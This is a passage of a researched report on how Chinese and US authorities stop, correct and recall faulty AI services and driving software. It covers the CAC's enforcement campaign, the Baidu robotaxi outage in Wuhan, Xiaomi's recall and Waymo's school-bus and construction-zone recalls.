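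The companies' changes varied. Huawei's app store began checking whether generative AI services had completed their filings and labelled their output. Alibaba improved its keyword blocking and its matching of content against digital fingerprints of known illegal material. Zhipu built a review model for text and other media that cross-checks difficult cases, such as a conversation in which the user's intention reverses after several turns. Xiyu identified and blocked attempts to use its AI to write viruses and phishing software. DeepSeek added software that looks for anomalies during the collection and preparation of training data, to stop malicious samples from secretly influencing its models.

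The CAC published neither a list of the 14,000 products that authorities acted against nor a breakdown by violation. "Dealt with" could mean a warning, a correction or a permanent closure, so readers cannot tell how many services stopped, how many returned or whether anyone checked them before they returned. The figures measure officials' activity and don't show that AI services became safer.

The results of a second phase, on content and the people who spread it, came out on 2 September. 新华网's *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第二阶段工作* (2026) counts more than 5.61 million items removed, 49,000 accounts punished, and 2,400 websites, apps and similar services dealt with. The CAC also described seven types of case, replacing most letters of the names with asterisks. Six concern what people had posted, including fake disaster footage and face-swapped celebrities. The seventh concerns AI products, several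 of which hosted agents with pornographic pictures or dialogue. The CAC listed warnings, fines, removal and closure for products that refused to correct the problem, but did not say which product received which penalty.

Enforcement has grown since the previous year. CGTN's *China tackles over 3,500 non-compliant AI products since April* (2025) reported that a similar campaign had dealt with more than 3,500 AI products by 20 June 2025. The first phase in 2026 covered about four times as many in a slightly longer period. Some of the difference may come from how offices count. TechNode's *Shanghai cracks down on illegal AI content on major platforms* (2025) reported that Shanghai's office alone had announced taking down about 2,700 agents eight days before the national figure. If a platform hosts thousands of user-made agents that all run on one model, removing them can add thousands to the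 total even if no system is corrected.

The most technical corrections came from Zhejiang, the province where Alibaba is based. Its CAC office had companies improve how well their models interpret meaning and run frequent regression tests, which check that a change has not broken something that used to work. The CAC did not publish the tests or the results, so other companies could not learn from them.

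### A hotline with fourteen categories

Members of the public can also report problems. In June 2026 the CAC opened a special section for AI on its existing complaints service, which can be reached by phone, website, app and social media. 新华网's *中央网信办举报中心开设“涉AI应用乱象举报专区”* (2026) reproduces the notice, which lists 14 kinds of problem. Seven are failings in AI services, such as missing filings, weak filters and poor safety management of open-source models. The other seven mostly concern content, such as false information, violent material and impersonation.

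None of the 14 categories covers a service that does not work properly, although a user who received a pornographic reply would easily find a suitable one. Someone whose chatbot miscalculated a loan repayment could try "AI products, services and apps that violate the rules", but would first need to know of a rule the chatbot had broken. The CAC's campaign results do not include the number of reports made through the channel or the number that led to action.

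### Changing the algorithms that manage couriers

Delivery and ride-hailing platforms are harder to correct because officials cannot remedy the harm by deleting anything. If a platform's delivery times endanger couriers, closing it would take away their income, so the useful remedy is to change the algorithm. The 2022 rules already required platforms that schedule work to protect workers' pay and rest, and to improve the algorithms used for orders, hours, rewards and penalties.

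Broader enforcement took years. 沈 (2026) reports in *中央社会工作部：开展平台算法综合治理，维护新就业群体合法权益* that a Communist Party department and other agencies started with eight major platforms in 2025 and extended the work to 25 national and local platforms in 2026. The department's spokesman said that unreasonable allocation of orders and opaque pay rules had improved. In some places the software now pauses a courier's delivery timer at a red light, so couriers no longer lose time by waiting and have less reason to run the light.

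On 8 October 2026 the labour ministry published 54 articles of draft rules for platform workers. The draft would require platforms to explain to workers the basic principles of their algorithms and how they operate (郭, 2026, *让数千万人走出算法之困，新就业形态迎首部专属规章*). A person would have to review any algorithm's decision to stop sending a worker orders or to ban their account. The draft also adopts a principle of taking the "middle" in algorithms, which means roughly that platforms should not set targets at the fastest pace their data will support. The consultation closed on 8 November.

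Unions have meanwhile negotiated directly with the companies. By 10 November, 18 major platforms in freight, ride-hailing, food delivery and parcel delivery had signed agreements on work rules and algorithms, covering more than 25 million workers. 东方财富网's *加强新就业形态劳动者权益保障 18家重点平台企业完成算法协商* (2026) reports that the All-China Federation of Trade Unions, the labour ministry and two business associations issued the guidelines for these talks. A federation official said the platforms' rules had become more transparent.

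The figure of 25 million is the number of workers covered by an agreement, and does not show whether their deliveries became safer. 第一财经's *18家重点平台企业完成算法协商 覆盖新就业形态劳动者逾2500万人* (2026) reports that the federation still planned to better monitor whether companies keep their promises, and to extend the agreements to local branches and to the partner firms that manage many of the workers. The platforms have agreed to corrections, but nobody has published accident rates from before and after the changes, so it is too early to say that the remedy works.

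### How far one regulator can reach

One explanation for China's approach is that a single authority can act quickly when it has power over the provider, the app store and the platform where the content spreads. The CAC has power over all three, so it doesn't have to wait for other regulators to act. In the first phase of its campaign, app stores checked filings, model companies adjusted their filters and provincial offices removed products, all within about ten weeks.

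It is much less certain how fast the system handles an individual failure. The campaign results do not include the dates when a particular fault was discovered or when the service stopped. The CAC announced its action against the three ByteDance apps almost eight months after the labelling rules took effect in September 2025, though the breaches may have been recent. A willing company can act faster than a regulator. OpenAI began replacing its sycophantic model within days, without a regulator's order.

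The CAC also shares more of its authority than this explanation suggests. In May 2025 a different body, the National Cybersecurity Information Center, publicly named 35 apps for collecting personal data illegally. OECD's *35 AI Chat Apps, Including Zhipu Qingyan and Kimi* (2025) records two well-known chatbots among them. A Party department, the labour ministry, unions and business groups were all involved in the response to courier algorithms, and more than five years passed between the first public outcry and the agreements of 2026. Central authority speeds up the removal of a product, for which an official needs only its name, much more than the redesign of an algorithm, which requires people to agree on what it should do instead.

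### Faults that break no content rule

The second common reading is that Chinese rules for online AI exist mainly to control content and barely address technical faults. The text of the 2023 measures largely supports this, since "illegal content" triggers the duty to stop, correct and report. The campaign also supports it, having counted millions of deleted items and described almost no malfunctions.

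There are exceptions, most of them recent. The companion rules require providers to correct systematic errors and protect users in a crisis, the cybersecurity rules cover software failures, and the red-light timer is a design change made for physical safety. Content control and technical safety can also overlap. A filter that stops a model from writing a virus protects people whatever the regulator's motive, and DeepSeek's checks for poisoned data would help against any kind of sabotage.

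But the reporting duties may not cover an ordinary chatbot that starts giving the wrong dose for a common medicine after an update. The 2023 measures require providers to make output more accurate and reliable, but a wrong dose is not obviously illegal content, so the duty to report might never apply. The companion rules exclude question answering. The fault is probably not a cybersecurity incident, because the network is undamaged, and the public hotline has no matching category. Health regulators might have their own powers over a service that offers medical care. The provider of a general chatbot could fix the fault within hours and have no clear duty to tell the CAC or the people who had already followed the advice.

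## How does China halt and recall self-driving and driver-assisted vehicles?

A chatbot in China can give dangerous advice without anyone having a clear duty to report it, but several authorities already have power over driverless cars. Cities decide which robotaxis may use their streets, MIIT decides which vehicle models may enter the market, police and transport officials supervise the roads, and SAMR runs recalls. Most of these authorities had to respond in spring 2026, after about 100 robotaxis belonging to the internet company Baidu stopped in traffic in Wuhan.

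### City permits and national approval

In Xiamen, for example, draft rules in 厦门市工信局's *厦门市智能网联汽车道路测试、示范应用、示范运营实施细则（2026年版）（征求意见稿）* (2026) divide the work among city agencies. The industry bureau coordinates and checks that each vehicle has the approvals it needs from MIIT. The transport bureau manages passenger and goods services, and traffic police issue temporary number plates and deal with accidents.

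A company advances in stages, first testing its cars on chosen roads, then carrying people or goods on a trial basis, then running a commercial pilot service. Shanghai's draft rules, *上海市智能网联汽车测试与示范实施办法（修订稿）*, add full commercial operation as a fourth stage and have a city data platform monitor the vehicles. A city can hold a company at one stage without proving that its cars have a defect, which SAMR would have to do to justify a recall.

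MIIT's approval depends on how much of the driving the car does. *China releases mandatory national standard for autonomous driving system safety* (Chi, 2026) explains the levels. A level 2 system assists a driver who must supervise it constantly. At level 3 the car drives itself within set limits but needs a driver ready to take over, and at level 4 it needs no driver inside its permitted area. Chinese authorities have issued more than 20,000 licences for testing and demonstration. MIIT has been slower to approve models for ordinary buyers. It gave its first conditional approvals for level 3 cars in December 2025, to two models on designated roads in Chongqing and Beijing.

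Those approvals belong to a national pilot that MIIT runs with three other ministries. The pilot's 2023 guide, *智能网联汽车准入和上路通行试点实施指南（试行）*, has a separate part on suspending and leaving the pilot. China Daily's *Four ministries collaborate in developing intelligent vehicles* lists "pilot suspension and exit" as one of five planned stages.

### Wuhan, 31 March 2026

At 20:57 on 31 March, cars from Baidu's robotaxi service, Apollo Go, began stopping on Wuhan's main roads and elevated expressways. TechNode's *Apollo Go robotaxi glitch in China's Wuhan triggers major traffic delays* (2026) describes several rear-end collisions and cars stopped in fast lanes with their hazard lights flashing. Police and company staff went from car to car to get the passengers out and tow the vehicles away. They had freed everyone by the early hours of 1 April.

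In a statement that day, police gave a "system failure" as the preliminary cause, reported no injuries, and left the underlying cause to further investigation. Li and Woo (2026), in *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say*, attribute the figure of at least 100 cars to a traffic officer in a video published by a news outlet, not to the police statement. Passengers could open the doors from inside, but some were afraid to step out into heavy traffic.

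The emergency channels worked for some passengers and failed for others. One man reached customer service within seconds of pressing the SOS button, was told of a network fault, and got out. Another had to call the hotline more than 20 times because the system kept cutting off his calls. Wang (2026) interviewed a third passenger for *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*. His journey, which normally takes 20 minutes, took nearly two hours, and the company offered him two free rides and two 20-yuan vouchers.

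Apollo Go's customer service first told Wang that the service in Wuhan was running again, but on 1 April it confirmed that the company had stopped taking orders across the city. Nobody has publicly established whether Baidu chose to suspend the service or the city told it to.

On 2 April an employee of Wuhan's transport bureau told reporters that an investigation into the root cause had begun and that the authorities would publish its findings and the company's corrections. 消费日报's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026) reports that promise, and also that several Apollo Go cars had stalled in Wuhan's streets in July 2024 and that the service paused that August because of a map fault.

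### The national order and the reported freeze

On 14 April departments of MIIT, the police ministry and the transport ministry met to order local checks nationwide. Local authorities had to assess their own supervision, correct problems and improve their emergency response. The official summary, *China Urges Orderly Road Testing of Intelligent Connected Vehicles* (People's Government of Hunan Province, 2026), refers only to "recent safety events" and does not name Baidu. *Robotaxi Incident Prompts China to Recheck Smart Car Road Tests* (Wang and Woo, 2026) links the order to Wuhan, which is the obvious reading because the failure there happened two weeks earlier.

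The ministries also planned a system to evaluate the technology's maturity and safety at the national, local and company levels, according to Internet Info Agency's (2026) account of the meeting. Digital Policy Alert reports that they also intended to develop liability rules. None of the official accounts mentions a halt to new permits.

The Star's *China suspends autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage*, a Bloomberg story from late April, cites unnamed people familiar with the matter who said that China had stopped issuing new licences for level 4 vehicles. They said that companies could not enlarge their fleets, begin new test projects or enter new cities, and that Baidu's Wuhan service would remain suspended while local authorities investigated. Reuters could not immediately verify the report and the three ministries did not respond to its questions, according to The Standard's *China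 suspends new autonomous vehicle permits after Baidu outage Bloomberg News reports*.

Bloomberg's sources were probably right about the freeze. A second story, The Star's *China resumes issuing robotaxi licenses after long freeze* (2026), cites people familiar with the matter who said that an industry-wide review had ended in late June and that some cities were gradually issuing permits again. Internet Info Agency's *Momenta Robotaxi Secures Shenzhen Road Testing Permit* (2026) reports that on 21 July, three days before that story, the driving-software company Momenta announced a permit to test robotaxis in Shenzhen, which fits the reported timing. But the permit does not prove that there was a freeze, and no ministry has published an order imposing or lifting one. Outsiders therefore cannot check the freeze's legal basis or what a city had to show before it could resume issuing permits.

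The freeze was also a limited form of containment. It restricted how many cars companies could add, but Pony.ai and WeRide, Baidu's two main rivals, said in April that their existing services were running normally. If other companies' cars were programmed to stop in the same way, they remained on the road during the review. Safety may not have been the only consideration. Bloomberg reported that regulators had frozen approvals for several months from late 2024, after people in Wuhan protested that robotaxis would take taxi drivers' jobs.

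The first new permits covered testing only. According to *Robotaxis en Chine* (Tessier, 2026), each city still had to make its own safety assessment, and Momenta could not yet carry passengers commercially without a safety driver. By October the carmaker Xpeng had a licence to carry paying passengers in Guangzhou. *China grants driverless car permits to VW and Xpeng* (China Economic Review, 2026) calls such "demonstration operations" the final major test before approval for commercial service. Pony.ai said in April that its preparations in Changsha were going to plan, and on 1 December *Pony.ai secures autonomous vehicle testing permits in Changsha* (Monika, 2026) reported that the company had received road-testing permits there.

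### Back in service without a published cause

Apollo Go returned to Wuhan at the start of August without a public announcement from Baidu. On 3 August, 凤凰网科技's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026) relayed a report that people could again order cars in the economic development zone, Caidian and Hanyang. These areas are mostly away from the city centre, where traffic is denser. Users who tried the service in the development zone in August completed their trips, but those in Caidian waited a long time without getting a car after the app accepted their orders.

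By early September, Baidu had not disclosed what caused the failure or what it had changed, and it had not answered a reporter's questions about the restart. The city does not appear to have published its promised findings by early December. The only official statement on the cause is still the preliminary one the police made the morning after the failure.

This makes it impossible to judge whether the return was safe. Starting with simpler roads is a sensible precaution, since a car that stops there will probably block fewer people. It may mean that Baidu or the city still had doubts about the repair, or that they were confident in it and were being careful. On 18 August Apollo Go updated the risk notice in its app to list network faults, lost communications, hacking and power failures as known risks, which users accept by ordering a ride. The notice does not explain what the car does if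 communications fail.

### A safe stop, a hundred times over

The most widely reported explanation is that the cars lost contact with Baidu's cloud, the remote computers that help run the service, and stopped where they were. Stopping was their "minimum-risk strategy", a fallback meant to bring a car to a safe state when it cannot continue normally. 数智研究社's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), a commentary published 100 days after the failure, presents this explanation as established fact.

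The claim that a network failure stopped the cars is a strong inference. Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, told Wang that so many cars stopping at once pointed to a breakdown in communication with the backend system more than to a fault in the driving software. An automated voice in one car and a company customer service agent also told passengers that the network was at fault. But analysts cited by TechNode thought a weakness in the algorithms was also possible. A simple loss of the cloud connection also doesn't explain why only about 100 cars stopped, since heise online's *Chinese authorities issue no new robotaxi licenses for now* puts the Wuhan fleet at more than 1,000. Many of the others may have been parked or connected to other servers, but only Baidu and the investigators could confirm that.

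Stopping is often a reasonable response when a single car has a problem, because other drivers can go around it and the operator can send someone to help. The screen in one of the stalled cars displayed a message that staff would arrive in about five minutes, which would have been plausible on an ordinary evening.

This reasoning assumes that cars fail one at a time. Suppose that each of 1,000 cars loses its connection once every 1,000 hours of driving, independently of the others. The operator would have about one stranded car to rescue in a typical hour. Now suppose that the cars lose their connection only when the cloud service they all depend on fails, which happens once every 1,000 hours. All 1,000 cars would then stop together, although the average would still be one stranded car per hour. Both fleets would get the same score on any safety test that counts failures per car.

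A mass stop also overwhelms the people and systems that make a single stop safe. In Wuhan the hotline was jammed, and rescue staff had to reach scores of cars through the congestion those cars had caused. Passengers on elevated roads had nowhere safe to walk. The cars probably stopped as designed, so a check of one vehicle might have found nothing wrong.

Zhu suggested that affected cars should ideally pull over to the roadside. To do this without the cloud, a car must be able to steer, detect its surroundings and choose a stopping place using only its own computers. Cars cannot always pull over safely, because some elevated roads have no shoulder and a car with damaged sensors may be safer stopping where it is. But a car that has lost only its connection can usually detect its surroundings as well as before. An operator could also stagger the response, so that cars finish their trips or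 leave the road at different times, and keep its emergency line on a separate system. Waymo has had the same problem as Baidu, when its robotaxis stalled in San Francisco during a power cut in December 2025.

Nobody has reported a recall of the Wuhan cars. City permits were probably more useful than a recall here, because the fault reportedly lay partly in a cloud service and a city can halt a fleet without identifying the defective component. But a recall would have required the company to describe a defect and a remedy publicly, as Xiaomi had to do about six months earlier.

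### Xiaomi's driver-assistance recall

Recalls matter more for cars that people own, because these cars need no city permit to be on the road. In March 2025 a Xiaomi SU7, an electric saloon, crashed on an expressway in Anhui province, killing three people. According to Xiaomi, the car was travelling at 116 km/h with driver assistance on as it approached roadworks. It warned of an obstacle and began to slow, and the driver took over shortly before it hit a concrete barrier.

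MIIT reacted first, calling carmakers to a meeting in Beijing on 16 April. Ren's *China to crack down on EV self-driving technology, ‘autonomous driving’ claims* describes the meeting as a response to the crash. SMM's *MIIT: Automobile producers must fully conduct combined driving assistance test verification* (2025) reports that officials told the companies to test driver assistance thoroughly, make its limits clear and stop exaggerating what it could do. Officials also told them to follow a notice on market access, recalls and online software updates that MIIT and SAMR had issued together in February.

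SAMR announced the recall of 116,887 standard-version SU7s on 19 September 2025, nearly six months after the crash. According to the recall filing, the car might fail to adequately recognise, warn of or handle certain extreme situations when level 2 motorway assistance was on. This increased the risk of a collision if the driver did not intervene in time. Xiaomi offered a free over-the-air software update as the remedy, so owners did not have to visit a garage. In China, as in the United States, such an update can count as a recall.

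SAMR did not mention the Anhui crash in its description of the defect. A connection is plausible, since driver assistance can handle a lane closed for roadworks badly, but the description doesn't establish one. Zoox's filing after the Las Vegas collision gave the speed above which the fault appeared and the manoeuvre that triggered it, so an independent engineer could design a test from it. SAMR's description is much vaguer. "Extreme situations" could refer to almost anything, so outsiders can't easily judge whether the update fixed the defect or only some examples of it.

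### How SAMR handles many carmakers at once

A much larger recall in August 2026 shows the reach of SAMR's powers, although the defect was not in an AI system. Regulators worried that people could not find the emergency door releases inside electric cars when the power failed. The Straits Times' *China flexes its car-safety chops with huge recall of Tesla, other cars* (2026) reports that nine carmakers, among them Tesla, Xiaomi and Leapmotor, agreed to fix a combined 4.3 million vehicles. They would add clearer labels and send software updates that lower the windows in an emergency.

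CNA's *China launches biggest ever auto recall campaign over door handle safety* (2026) reports that eleven carmakers launched recalls and software updates on the same day, 21 August. Some of these actions may fall outside the nine-company total, but rival companies with differently designed cars still acted together on one type of hazard, which is very unlikely to be a coincidence. SAMR did not answer Reuters' questions, so the public does not know how it brought them together. In July, NHTSA had responded to a petition about the door releases on some 180,000 Teslas by saying that rule-making was the better way to address the problem.

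This ability could be valuable if several brands used the same faulty driving software from one supplier, because SAMR would not have to wait for each brand to have its own crash. But a software fault is harder to prove than a badly labelled lever, which a regulator can see by sitting in the car. To recall the driving software of nine companies, SAMR would need test results or data from the cars showing that each system fails in the same dangerous situation.

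### The standards that apply from 2027

Two mandatory national standards, which set requirements for the product before it goes on sale, should make some of that evidence easier to get after a failure.

| | Driver assistance | Automated driving |
|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2027 | 1 July 2027 |
| Systems covered | Level 2: single-lane, multi-lane and navigation-assisted driving | Levels 3 and 4, except automated parking |
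| Data recording | Sets baseline requirements | A separate mandatory standard covers data recorders |
| Lost communications | Driver is supervising throughout | The approval draft required the car to cope using its own systems |
| Company responsibility | Safety guarantees, user instructions and training | Safety management from design through operation on the road |

The driver-assistance standard covers systems found in about 70% of new passenger cars in China. Xinhua's *China issues mandatory standard for combined driver assistance systems* (2026) reports that the standard is meant to support market approval, quality supervision and "post-event traceability", or working out afterwards what happened. After a crash like the one in Anhui, records could help investigators establish when the system detected the obstacle and when it alerted the driver. How much the records help will depend on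 who can read them and how quickly.

The standard requires an automated driving system to drive at least as safely as a competent and attentive person, without posing unreasonable risks to its users or anyone else on the road. A competent driver would not stop in the fast lane of an elevated road because their phone lost its signal, so the reported behaviour in Wuhan would probably fail that test. The standard also specifies when and how a car must carry out its minimum-risk strategy.

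The version that the drafters finished on 16 June contained the rule most relevant to Wuhan. According to 数智研究社, if communications become unstable or remote help fails, the car must respond reasonably using its own onboard systems and may not leave the problem to a remote operator. MIIT released the final standard on 4 August. Chi's account of it covers minimum-risk strategies but does not confirm that this wording survived. Even if it did, a "reasonable" response would be hard to test for. A test on one car could show that it pulls over when engineers cut its connection, but not what happens when a whole fleet looks for a place to stop on the same ring road.

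Companies will have to test in simulation, on closed tracks and on public roads, and keep managing safety after the cars are in use. *China unveils first mandatory safety rules for autonomous vehicles* (2026) adds that level 3 cars must monitor whether the driver is ready to take over, and that makers must explain the system's limits in manuals, on websites and on the car's displays. MIIT is setting up three kinds of check: an assessment of the company's capabilities, a review of its safety case (its documented argument that the system is safe enough) and confirmatory tests. Many companies helped draft the standard, including a subsidiary of Baidu, which has more experience than most of what can go wrong in a large fleet but also has an interest in rules that its own cars can pass.

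A draft revision of the road traffic law, which went to its first reading on 25 August 2026, would also shift responsibility to the manufacturer or importer if a car broke a traffic rule with automated driving switched on. A company that blamed something other than the automated system would have to prove it, according to 消费日报. The draft would also require self-driving cars to be registered and to pass a test of compliance with traffic rules.

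OECD's *Autonomous Vehicle Malfunction in Wuhan Prompts Chinese Road Safety Law Reform* (2026) presents the draft as a result of the Wuhan failure, but the summary is AI-generated and the two events may only have coincided. The draft would give manufacturers a strong reason to keep good driving records, because they would need them to defend themselves. It would help the public less in a case like Wuhan unless someone were also required to publish the findings from those records.

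## How does the United States recall driving software, and do the fixes work?

In the United States, a company that finds a safety defect in its driving software has to describe the defect and the repair in a public filing. The public therefore learns much more than it did after Wuhan, including that some repairs are inadequate. Waymo updated its robotaxis in November 2025 to stop them passing school buses and in June 2026 to keep them out of freeway construction zones, but similar incidents followed both updates.

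### From crash report to recall query

The procedure usually starts with a report of a problem. Since 2021 NHTSA has required the companies it names to report certain crashes involving self-driving systems or level 2 driver assistance. NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), in force since 16 June 2025, applies if the system was on at any time from 30 seconds before the crash until the end of the crash. The company has five days to report if someone died or went to hospital, if an air bag went off, or if a vehicle hit a pedestrian, cyclist or other person outside a car. For self-driving cars, the five-day deadline also applies if a vehicle needs towing after the crash.

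Self-driving companies report their less serious crashes once a month. These include any crash likely to have caused more than $1,000 of damage, and crashes with less damage if the car hit something or was the only vehicle involved. A company that reports late or untruthfully risks a penalty of up to $27,874 a day.

The 2025 version of the order requires less reporting than earlier ones. Consumer Reports objected in *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program* that driver-assistance crashes no longer count merely because a car needed towing. If a car on driver assistance hits a barrier and has to be towed, but nobody goes to hospital and no air bag opens, its maker need not report the crash. The order lasts three years from its issue in April 2025, and NHTSA plans to make it a permanent regulation.

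The order does not cover near misses. When members of the public proposed changes, NHTSA replied in *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) that reports of near misses would add to the industry's burden. It said it also relies on complaints and media reports to decide what to investigate.

The reporting system worked as intended after a crash in Santa Monica, California. On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car struck and slightly injured a child who had run out from behind a double-parked vehicle near a primary school. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), Waymo told the agency the same day and filed the required report on 28 January. NHTSA opened an investigation that day into whether the car had been careful enough around schoolchildren.

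Such an investigation begins as a preliminary evaluation, which NHTSA can upgrade to a deeper engineering analysis. The agency can demand documents, video and written answers from the company. If the company decides that its product has a safety defect, it files a recall report giving the number of vehicles, the defect, the chronology and the remedy. NHTSA checks the report for gaps and publishes it. The company must then file eight quarterly progress reports and three annual ones.

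These reports count only repaired vehicles, so they add little when a company owns its whole fleet and has updated every car before it files. If NHTSA doubts that the remedy worked, it opens a recall query to examine whether the repair was adequate and why incidents continued.

### Why companies call their recalls voluntary

Companies often describe a recall as "voluntary", which means only that NHTSA did not order it. A manufacturer that knows of a safety defect is legally required to report and remedy it, even if the agency has not asked it to.

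If a manufacturer refuses to issue a recall, NHTSA can hear the company's side, formally decide that a defect exists, and order the company to notify owners and provide a remedy. The company can fight the order in court, where NHTSA would have to prove its case. Both sides usually have reasons to settle before then, because the company avoids a public fight over whether its cars are dangerous and the agency gets a repair sooner.

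NHTSA is much weaker at containment. It issues no robotaxi permits that it could suspend, although it can ask a court to stop a company from breaking vehicle safety law. In 2026 it withdrew its proposal for a voluntary programme to evaluate automated vehicles and their operators, according to the law firm Crowell's summary, *NHTSA proposes updates to federal brake standards for autonomous vehicles* (2026). Whether cars stay on the road during an investigation is therefore mostly up to the company and, in some states, state regulators.

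### Why Waymo's cars drove past school buses

American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, because children may be crossing. On 22 September 2025 a driverless Waymo in Atlanta stopped for such a bus and then drove around it, passing close to students getting off.

Nobody was hit, so the standing order did not require a report, and NHTSA learned of the event from the media. It opened an investigation on 17 October. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) explains that the agency thought one video was enough because Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week, so similar incidents had very likely happened already.

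Waymo explained the fault in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its cars had a feature meant to keep them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. In mid-September, the company widely deployed a release that changed how the software predicted other road users' behavior. The new predictions could lead the software to treat a car waiting behind or beside a school bus as blocking the bus, and to move the car forward to clear the path. The feature had not caused this problem before the release.

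Waymo's engineers identified the problem in October, and on 30 October an internal committee decided to send out a fix without waiting for the next regular update. The company installed it between 5 and 17 November. The cars had kept running for the eight weeks since the first known event.

In a letter to Waymo quoted by the trade magazine School Bus Fleet, the school district in Austin, Texas, complained of five violations after Waymo had reassured it in a letter of 5 November. Some of those cars may not yet have had the update, since the rollout took until 17 November. But the district also reported an incident on 1 December, according to techyes' *Waymo school buses probe*, a repost of a news article. The district had asked Waymo to stay away from schools at pick-up and drop-off times, and NHTSA emailed on 24 November to ask whether the company had done so or planned to.

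Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reported on 5 December that Waymo considered its recent fixes sufficient and refused the district's request to suspend service. The district could not force a suspension because Waymo did not need a permit from it.

The recall report, dated 10 December, covered the driving systems in 3,067 cars, all of which already had the update. Waymo listed 12 traffic citations linked to the defect, the last on 14 November, and no collisions. By then, Texas officials had counted at least 19 illegal passes in Austin alone, so at least seven are missing from Waymo's list. Either police issued no citations for them or Waymo attributed them to something else.

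### The remote agent who answered "No"

On the morning of 12 January 2026, eight weeks after the update, an empty Waymo in Austin came towards a school bus that was picking up students. The car was the first vehicle to stop. It then sent a question to remote assistance, the staff who advise cars from a distance: "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Michigan answered "No". The car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out.

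This account comes from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency that investigates transport accidents. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), which presents its preliminary findings, reports that five other vehicles also passed the bus. The NTSB is investigating this and similar incidents in Austin, with Waymo and the school district as parties. The agency can determine a probable cause and recommend changes, but it cannot order a recall.

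The January failure differs from the one Waymo had recalled. The remedy stopped the software from treating its own stationary car as an obstruction. In January the software stopped correctly and requested help, but a remote agent gave it the wrong answer. A correction might involve training, a clearer video feed, or a rule requiring a second check before an agent clears a car to pass a bus. NHTSA had already asked about the role of remote assistance in deciding whether a car could pass a stopped bus, as part of the first item in *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), which it sent on 3 December.

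The same request shows how detailed a federal investigation can be. NHTSA asked for video starting at least 30 seconds before each violation, a brief explanation of the software's decisions, and every relevant design change since March 2020. It also asked how many times each car had encountered a stopped school bus. Waymo had until 20 January to answer and could ask NHTSA to keep business information confidential.

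### What it means that most incidents came after the fix

On 6 November 2026 NHTSA replaced its school-bus investigation with a recall query covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. The Reuters article *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (Coglianese, 2026) reports that most of the incidents occurred after the remedy was complete. NHTSA will assess the remedy and look for the causes of the later incidents.

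The finding does not show that the fix made no difference or made things worse, because the periods before and after the fix differ so much in length. The faulty release had been in wide use for only about nine weeks when Waymo finished the update, and the query opened almost a year after that.

As an invented example, suppose that Waymo's cars illegally passed two buses a week for those nine weeks, then one every two weeks for 40 school weeks after the fix. More than half of the incidents (20 of 38) would have come after the fix, even though the weekly rate had fallen by three quarters. The real numbers could show a smaller improvement or none, and Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), a blog post that quotes the filing, points out that the total is hidden from the public.

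The later incidents may also have other causes. The recall addressed one software fault, while NHTSA's investigation covered any illegal pass and even cars that passed a bus preparing to load. If remote agents caused many of the later incidents, the repair could have worked as Waymo described and still left children at risk.

The finding does show that the cars kept passing buses after the company had completed its remedy. A school district cares more about the violation than about which component caused it. Shepardson (2025) reported in *Waymo to Issue Recall Over Self-Driving Vehicles Driving Past Stopped School Buses* that Waymo believed its updates had "meaningfully improved" performance. That may be true, but such an improvement falls well short of obeying the law at every bus.

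Waymo also says it has had no school-bus citation since March 2026 (St-Pierre, 2026, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo*). This is encouraging, but a violation leads to a citation only if a camera or an officer catches it and someone follows up. The company told local television in January that its cars handle "thousands of school bus encounters weekly" (Education Week, 2026). NHTSA could sort the incidents by cause and use the number of encounters to calculate a violation rate for each software version, and publishing those rates would settle most of the argument over whether the fixes work.

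NHTSA has had similar doubts about a remedy before. Tesla's December 2023 recall of Autopilot added warnings and checks meant to keep drivers attentive. In April 2024 the agency closed its original investigation, concluding that Autopilot monitored drivers too weakly for how much it let them do. It had found at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse apparently played a part. It opened a recall query at the same time because updated cars had continued to crash, and because owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and could easily reverse that part.

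### Recalls that begin with a map

On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo car reached a flooded section of a 40 mph road. It detected that the water might be too deep and slowed down, but still drove in. The same day Waymo used weather controls and map changes to bar its cars from higher-speed roads at times and places with an increased risk of flooding. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) covers 3,791 vehicles and calls these restrictions an interim remedy.

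Limits like these work quickly but leave the fault in place. If a road floods where neither the forecast nor the map showed a risk, the car could still drive onto it. Waymo was still developing a final remedy when it filed. NHTSA told the company to submit an amended report describing one in its letter of 11 May, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026).

Construction zones were a harder problem. On 11 April one Waymo in Phoenix drove past a ramp closure sign into a planned freeway construction zone, and on 19 April five more did so. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars got information about closures. On 18 May seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes that were under construction. Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day.

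The cars share their software, and in both places they repeated one another's mistake within a day. Marking a closure on the map after the first car enters it could protect every later car.

Waymo decided on a recall on 8 June. The version of *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) dated 17 June gave little detail about the remedy beyond "software improvements" and additional protocols. In an amended version dated 2 July, Waymo explained that the software had failed to recognise construction zones or had given too much priority to avoiding other hazards. The update improved recognition of the zones, changed those priorities and slowed the car if it might be in one.

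Waymo began installing the update on 16 June, resumed some freeway driving on 25 June and had updated every driverless vehicle by 29 June. The report does not include the test results Waymo relied on when it decided to resume freeway driving.

### California closes the freeways

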